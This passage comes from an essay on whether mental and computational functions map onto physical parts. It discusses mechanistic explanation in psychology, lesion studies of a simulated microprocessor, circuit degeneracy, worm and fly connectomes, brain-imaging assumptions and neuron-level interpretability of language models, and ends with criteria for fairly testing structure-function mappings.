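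Under the first of these criteria, only the pattern that both descriptions share belongs to the two-range gate itself. The gate is not intrinsically AND or OR, since reversing the labels turns one into the other. This answer is unique and agrees with Dewhurst's, but reaching it means rejecting the question of which function the gate really computes.

Ma and Kanai hold that a choice of variables, unlike a choice of labels, can be wrong about how a system behaves, because interventions on the variables may not have the effects we predicted. Once we have chosen the variables and the permitted interventions, they think the system's dynamics can determine the right level of detail, for example the level that maximises Hoel's effective information. But they acknowledge that different measures can select different levels, and they don't claim to have a rule within the system that chooses the variables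 and interventions. Their answer is therefore unique only given choices that we have to make on other grounds.

Kanai and Ma's follow-up, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), shows how much depends on those choices. It starts with a method that uses only a system's inputs and outputs, and treats two states as the same if they would lead to the same outputs for every possible series of future inputs. Once we fix what counts as an input and an output, this gives a unique structure. But a lookup table that reproduces all the system's outputs has the same structure, so we can't use the method to find out how the system works inside.

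To bring in the inside, they add interventions on internal variables and measurements of them. One of their examples has two binary variables, *x* and *y*, and an input *u*. At each step,

new *x* = old *y*
new *y* = old *x* XOR *u*

and the output is *x*. We can build this with two parts that change at every step, or with a separate pair of parts for each step. For any series of inputs up to a fixed length, both devices give the same outputs. But if we want to hold *y* at 1 throughout, we have to hold one part in the first device and a whole row of parts in the second. By the richer standard, then, the two devices have different structures. Kanai and Ma leave open whether this standard always gives a unique smallest structure, as the input-output method does.

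Their approach also distinguishes the two circuits for judging pairs if we allow changes to only one variable at a time. Changing *B*₁ changes the answer in the original circuit, while changing *D*₁ in the new one does not. But if rewiring *D*₂ also counts as an intervention, we can reproduce every change to the original circuit in the new one, and the approach no longer distinguishes them. Kanai and Ma say the permitted interventions should reflect a system's physical organisation. That seems reasonable for a circuit whose wires we can see, but in a brain we would first have to find out which parts we can change separately.

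## Testing whether functions map onto parts

People who explain the brain often assume that its functions correspond to its parts, so that one region stores memories and another directs attention. The strong form of this assumption requires that each function belong to exactly one part, that the part have no other function, and that both conditions hold in every context. Even the adder doesn't meet these requirements, because the gate that computes A XOR B in each column is used to compute both the sum digit and the carry.

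We can drop any one of these conditions and still have a claim worth testing. Several parts may share one function, as both kidneys regulate the blood. One part may have several functions, as the XOR gate does. A part's function may also change with the context, as when a computer's register holds a player's score at one moment and a screen position the next. If we drop all three, the remaining claim is only that some parts perform each function whenever it occurs. Hardly anyone denies that, and it gives an experimenter almost nothing to test.

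### Whether functions have to answer to parts

Psychologists often explain a capacity by dividing it into simpler ones, a method that philosophers call functional analysis. For example, they divide memory into encoding, storage and retrieval, usually without saying which parts of the brain do these things. Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue that such an analysis is an incomplete sketch of a mechanism, and that it becomes a full mechanistic explanation once somebody fills in the missing structure. Their reasoning is roughly this:

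1. A functional analysis explains a capacity only if the system really uses the simpler capacities. Otherwise it is just one possible way to divide up the task.
2. A system uses those capacities because its parts act on one another in certain ways.
3. So an analysis that explains something already makes claims about parts, although it doesn't identify them.
4. So if no parts match the analysis, the analysis has to change.

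They apply the last step to memory, where they think psychologists will have to revise their account if research on the brain forces us to merge or split encoding, storage and retrieval. Most of the dispute is about how closely the parts have to match the functions.

Barberis distinguishes the claim that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are distinct kinds of explanation from the claim that they are autonomous. Piccinini and Craver reject both. Since autonomy implies distinctness, they attack autonomy by arguing against distinctness. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver support a claim about what functional analyses are by appealing to what such analyses should be. This objection is reasonable, because psychologists could be giving a different kind of explanation even if they ought to be giving a mechanistic one.

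In *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, Rumana (2025) defends a narrower version of that argument and discusses an experiment that seems to count against the broader one. In 1969 Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and then asked whether a test number had been on it. If people stop searching when they find a match, they should answer faster when the number was on the list. For example, if each comparison takes 40 milliseconds, searching a list of six numbers would take 140 milliseconds on average when the number was there and 240 when it wasn't. Sternberg found no such difference and concluded that people check the whole list every time.

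This explains why people take equally long whether or not there is a match, and it doesn't mention any part of the brain. Rumana accepts that Piccinini and Craver's argument fails for contrastive questions like this one and for explanations of general types of behaviour, but thinks it is more plausible for a full explanation of what one person did on one occasion, which would have to include the parts involved. Sternberg's result also illustrates Piccinini and Craver's worry about merely possible analyses, because a brain that compared the test number with every item at once, and waited for the slowest comparison, could also take equally long in both cases.

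### Models that cut across the brain

Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argues that a model of a psychological capacity can be good without mapping onto parts of the brain. One of Weiskopf's examples is ALCOVE, a model of how people sort things into categories. It compares a new object with remembered ones and gives more weight to features that receive more attention.

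Suppose an animal differs from a remembered cat by one unit of size, and from a remembered dog by one unit of shape. Let *a* be the share of attention that goes to shape. In a simplified version of the model,

distance = *a* × (difference in shape) + (1 − *a*) × (difference in size)

similarity = e^(−distance)

and the probability of calling the animal a cat is its similarity to the cat divided by the sum of both similarities. If attention is evenly split, both distances are 0.5 and the probability is 50 per cent. If *a* is 0.9, the distances are 0.1 for the cat and 0.9 for the dog, and the probability rises to 69 per cent.

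In the model, attention acts at a particular place between the input and the memories. Weiskopf thinks the brain need not contain any such place, as long as its organisation has the same effect. He calls this functional abstraction, dividing a system by what it does rather than by its physical groupings. A related technique, reification, treats something as a single stable object when no such object exists. For instance, Just and Carpenter's model of sentence comprehension has a limited supply of "activation", which in the brain corresponds to a mixture of neurotransmitter function, metabolic support and the condition of the connections.

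These examples count against the strong assumption but not against every weaker one. If *a* describes something real, something in the brain must change when a person pays more attention to shape, and that change must affect how the person sorts animals. The change could be spread over many regions. Just, Carpenter and Varma estimated that almost every cognitive task activates a network of about four to ten regions in each hemisphere.

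Povich replies in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* that ALCOVE and Weiskopf's other main examples are mechanism sketches. Povich relies on a method in which researchers fit a model to people's behaviour and then look for brain signals that rise and fall with the model's internal quantities. Such a signal is some evidence that a part of the brain computes the quantity, but the part could track the quantity without computing it.

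The philosopher Catherine Stinson uses memory as a counterexample to Piccinini and Craver. After surgeons removed much of the hippocampus from a patient known as HM, he could no longer form lasting new memories of events. Researchers then searched the hippocampus for mechanisms of encoding, storage and retrieval, with little success. Recordings from rats instead revealed cells that respond to the animal's location. Other studies have cast doubt on whether encoding and retrieval are separate operations in the brain, and on whether short-term and long-term memory are separate systems.

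Psychologists nevertheless still use these distinctions to design experiments, and clinicians use them to help patients remember what they learned in therapy. Stinson concludes that findings about the brain shouldn't automatically overrule a successful psychological model. Unlike Weiskopf, Stinson thinks such a model can still be mechanistic if it identifies real causes, even if those causes are not separate parts.

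The memory model's continued success is a good reason to keep it, but it doesn't show how memory works. The ideal gas law is also useful to people who know nothing about molecules. The model can describe a real pattern in what people remember and predict which exercises will help them, whether or not storage and retrieval are separate operations.

### A function that belongs to a whole network

Egan gives an example in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms* in which the function still seems not to map onto parts, even though neuroscientists have a detailed account of the neurons. The network that keeps the eyes in position receives signals about eye velocity and adds them up. If the eyes start straight ahead and the signals call for a movement of 10 degrees right and then 4 degrees left, the network holds the eyes 6 degrees to the right. People can hold their eyes still for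 20 seconds or more in complete darkness, so the network must store the position.

In the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's model, every unit connects to every other unit, and only the state of the whole network represents an eye position. Egan argues that the model therefore violates the mapping requirement that Kaplan and Craver defend, since the network's output doesn't correspond to the state of any of its components. Yet calling the network an integrator seems to explain a good deal, because we understand integration independently of neurons and can use it to predict the network's output for signals nobody has tried.

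Egan's example shows that this function does not map onto any part within the network. But the network is part of the larger mechanism that moves the eyes, along with a second network that uses the stored position to control the muscles. At that level, the function maps onto a single part, the first network. Egan thinks that a looser mapping requirement would demand only that some neural hardware carries out the computation. But the claim that this particular network carries it out is more specific, because it implies that damage to the network should make the eyes drift when they should stay still.

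William Bechtel and Robert Richardson treated localisation as a research strategy in their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*. Researchers divide a capacity into operations, divide the system into parts, and try to match the operations to the parts. Bechtel and Richardson expected this to work best in nearly decomposable systems, whose parts interact weakly, and they described systems in which it would fail. On this view, a researcher can look for a memory store without assuming that one must exist. But Stinson thinks that looking for memory stores slowed the discovery of what the hippocampus does.

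### Testing the tests on a microprocessor

An experiment may fail to find a mapping because the mapping doesn't exist or because the method is poor. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, separated these possibilities by applying neuroscientists' methods to a system whose workings engineers already understood. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. The simulation gives the state of each of the processor's 3,510 transistors. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's "behaviours", but studied only how the games started up.

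"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes removing transistors one at a time from a simulated chip running three video games, much as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each affected only one or two games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as those in a full adder, that one game happened to need and another didn't, but someone who didn't know the design might conclude that some of them were dedicated to Donkey Kong.

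We would get the same kind of result from our arithmetic unit if we tested it on only two sums, 6 plus 3 and 4 plus 3. Cutting the carry wire between the second and third columns spoils only the first sum, so we might call it the "6 plus 3" wire. If we tried more sums, we would find that the wire matters whenever the second column produces a carry.

Jonas and Kording's other methods were misleading in different ways.

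| Method | Result | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to certain brightnesses | The examples they examined have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Testing whether past activity in one area helps predict activity in another | In Pitfall, the accumulator doesn't seem to affect the registers | It does affect them |
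| Summarising the activity of all the transistors with six patterns | Some patterns match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | These signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

The chip has a good structure-function mapping. Engineers can point to the area that does arithmetic and the areas that hold registers, and they know how each area's outputs depend on its inputs. So the experiment shows that popular methods can miss a real mapping and suggest a false one, even with complete and noiseless data, but it gives no reason to doubt that such mappings exist.

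A defender of these methods could call a processor an unfair test because it uses the same circuits for every program, whereas a mammal's brain is much more specialised, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge. They also think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. But neuroscientists rarely have a task that requires only one operation, and Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. They recommend first trying new methods on systems with known designs.

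### Different circuits with the same rhythm

A mapping can also fail because of degeneracy, in which different structures perform the same function. A pair of kidneys is not a clear example, because the two have much the same structure.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, modelled a small circuit that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Three types of cell fire bursts in turn, in a repeating rhythm. Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of the circuit, with different combinations of cell properties and synapse strengths. About 2 per cent produced a rhythm within the range found in real animals. Some versions with almost identical rhythms had very different cells and synapses. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* later compared 100 models of this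 kind and found that the rhythm tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the cells' own channels.

These results rule out a mapping from the rhythm to one set of channel and synapse strengths, but the rhythm could still map onto cells, because the three cells burst in the same order in all the successful versions. A function may therefore map consistently onto parts at one level but not at the level below.

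Degeneracy also makes averages unreliable. Suppose a rhythm is normal only when the product of two conductances is 12. One healthy animal might have conductances of 2 and 6, and another might have 6 and 2. The average of each conductance is 4, but a circuit with both conductances at 4 has a product of 16, so its rhythm would be abnormal. A model built from the averages of many healthy animals could therefore fail to produce a normal rhythm.

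### What a wiring diagram predicts

Knowing how the parts of a nervous system are connected might let us work out what each part does. Biologists can test this in the roundworm *C. elegans* because they have mapped the connections among all its neurons.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate neurons in the heads of 113 worms, one neuron at a time. They recorded how the other neurons responded and measured 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of those possible in the head. By a strict statistical standard, 1,310 pairs, or about 6 per cent, showed a reliable response. Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other, but many such pairs reliably showed no response.

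Signals can also take indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues built a simulation that included every route in the wiring diagram. It correctly identified some of the pairs with strong responses, but its predictions of response size had an *R*² below zero, meaning they were worse than predicting the average response for every pair. Agreement was still poor after the team adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements, without adding new connections.

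Part of the explanation is that neurons can communicate without synapses, by releasing neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid. The wiring diagram predicted responses somewhat better in mutant worms with defects in this release. The team also found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only in this way. The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing connections, but activating it produced strong responses in several neurons that the simulation had predicted would stay quiet. In the mutants, these responses were weak or absent.

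Some of the disagreement may be due to the simulation's assumptions or to the animals, which the team had immobilised and which were less active than ordinary worms. The worm's functions could still belong to parts, but the disagreement shows that a list of neurons and synapses leaves out some of the parts and activities that matter. The atlas has since become a standard for testing models. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulation in which researchers stimulated, one at a time, a group of neurons involved in crawling to produce a map they could compare with the atlas.

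Wiring has been more informative in the fruit fly's visual system. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network with the measured connections of 64 cell types. They didn't know the properties of the individual cells and synapses, so they adjusted these until the network could detect visual motion. They never fitted the network to recordings of neurons, yet its activity agreed with the results of 26 earlier studies. Knowing the wiring and the function of the whole circuit was enough to predict a good deal about what its parts do.

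In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar tested whether knowing a network's connections is enough to predict the activity of its neurons. They used an artificial "teacher" network in place of a brain and trained a "student" network, with the same connections but different cell properties, to reproduce the teacher's output. The student often succeeded even though its neurons behaved quite differently from the teacher's. But when it was also trained to match recordings from a small share of the teacher's neurons, it could predict the activity of the rest.

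In a chain of two neurons, the first might multiply its input by an unknown number *g*₁, and the second might multiply the result by *g*₂. If an input of 1 gives an output of 6, then *g*₁ and *g*₂ could be 2 and 3, 3 and 2, or any other pair whose product is 6. We know the wiring and the function of the whole chain, but we can't tell how active the first neuron is. We can work out both numbers if we record from the first neuron.

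The two studies are compatible. Lappalainen and colleagues found that their approach works better when neurons have few connections, as they do in the fly. In their model, all cells of one type shared the same properties, so it had far fewer unknown parameters than neurons.

Whether functions map onto parts also depends on what we want to predict. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that in a model of a fly larva's brain, the number and strength of each neuron's connections largely determine the overall response, while the exact wiring determines where inputs go. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a simulated fly nervous system that produces some behaviour without training. An experimenter who measured only overall responses might therefore accept a mapping that assigned the wrong functions to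 particular neurons.

### Mapping the human brain

Researchers who study people usually can't activate neurons one by one, so they rely heavily on brain scans. A typical study compares brain activity during a task that involves some mental function with activity during a similar task that doesn't. Stinson points out that almost any two tasks will produce some differences in activity, and that a lenient statistical threshold will turn some of them into bright spots on an image. A bright spot is therefore weak evidence that the region performs the function.

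In *Improving the study of brain-behavior relationships by revisiting basic assumptions*, Christiana Westlin and colleagues (2023) argue that many studies of brain and behaviour rest on three assumptions that may be false. The first is that a mental category, such as fear or memory, depends on a specific group of neurons in one place. The second is that each category has its own group, and the third is that the group works independently of the rest of the brain, the body and the surroundings. These are close to the conditions of the strong assumption. Westlin and colleagues think that false assumptions like these, as well as poor methods, may help explain why so many findings in the field fail to replicate.

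Suppose people can do a task with any one of three networks, and they use each network alone on a third of the trials. A network's signal rises by 3 per cent when it is in use, so it rises by only 1 per cent on average across all trials. If a study can detect only changes of 2 per cent or more, it will find none of the networks. If it can detect changes of 1 per cent, it will find all three, which may suggest that they work together even though they never do. A second group of people who favoured one of the networks would produce a different map.

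The argument doesn't show that degeneracy causes most failures to replicate. Small samples and noisy measurements also produce such failures, even if each function always maps onto the same part. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could collect many trials from each person. If noise is the problem, each person's results should settle into one pattern as the data accumulate. Under degeneracy, the trials should keep falling into several distinct patterns even when the person's behaviour is similar.

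### One job for each artificial neuron

Researchers can record and change every unit in a trained artificial network, but they have still reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In Geiger and colleagues' example, the expected algorithm matched a network only after the network's variables were rotated, which suggests that single neurons were the wrong parts to look at.

Two reports make individual neurons look more promising. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, argues that most neurons are understandable on their own. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if we count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports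 that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

These findings are compatible with the earlier one because they concern different networks and answer a different question. Even if every neuron has one function, a step in an algorithm may need many neurons. Suppose one neuron responds only to small numbers and another only to large ones. Each has one function, but neither alone represents how large the number is. To change the represented size from small to large, we have to turn the first neuron down and the second up. The difference between their activations captures this change, and a rotation can make that difference a single variable.

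These reports don't imply a real conflict. Their findings would conflict if the neurons in one network each had one job, but single neurons also mixed two unrelated steps of the algorithm on the same inputs.

The newer findings also don't establish the strong assumption. A neuron with one main job may also have minor ones, and a neuron that never contributes two unrelated concepts at once might still contribute different concepts on different occasions. If we count positive and negative activity separately, a neuron with two jobs can count as two parts with one job each. That may be right if later units treat the two kinds of activity differently, but it changes what we mean by a part. We also can't extend the result to brains without further evidence, since a biological neuron with working dendrites does much more than one of these units.

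### What a fair test requires

To test a mapping fairly, we have to fix it before we see the results meant to support it. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that a good fit is weak evidence if we adjusted a flexible mapping to get it. An experimenter could use half the data to decide which neurons carry which variable, then use that mapping, unchanged, to predict the other half.

The model of reward learning lets us make specific predictions. Suppose one group of neurons carries the estimated value *V* and another carries the error, *R* − *V*. With a value of 4 and a reward of 10, the error is 6. If we stimulate the value neurons so that *V* becomes 6, the error signal should fall to 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate should be 6.4.

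We also have to intervene on several parts at once. If we raise *V* to 6 and hold the error neurons at 6, the new estimate should be 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.6. A different result would suggest that the value neurons affect learning by a route that bypasses the error neurons, or that the error neurons aren't the only ones that carry the error. Changing one group at a time could miss this. Randi and colleagues also call for experiments that stimulate several neurons together, to find interactions that their atlas can't show.

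The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. Jonas and Kording's chip has 3,510 transistors but more than six million pairs of them. Nobody could test every combination in a brain, so we have to use the mapping to choose which ones to test. In the learning example, we would test the value and error neurons together because, according to the mapping, they should interact.

The test should include new conditions too. If the reward drops to 2 while *V* is 6, the error is −4, and the error neurons should fire below their usual rate. A group that only signalled that a reward had arrived might pass the earlier tests with large rewards and fail this one. We would also learn from new conditions that the "6 plus 3" wire carries a digit in many other sums.

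Finally, we need to compare our mapping with a rival that has had the same chance to succeed. Predicting 90 per cent of the results gives little support to our mapping if assigning the same variables to randomly chosen groups of neurons predicts 88 per cent. The rival should have as many adjustable parameters as the original and make different predictions for at least some of the interventions. In the learning example, a useful rival would spread both variables over both groups. It would predict that stimulating either group changes the value and the error together, even when we hold the other group fixed.

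If a mapping fails, we can try other parts, such as larger groups of neurons or the neuropeptides that pass between them. But we then have to test the new mapping on new data, because the old results helped us choose it.
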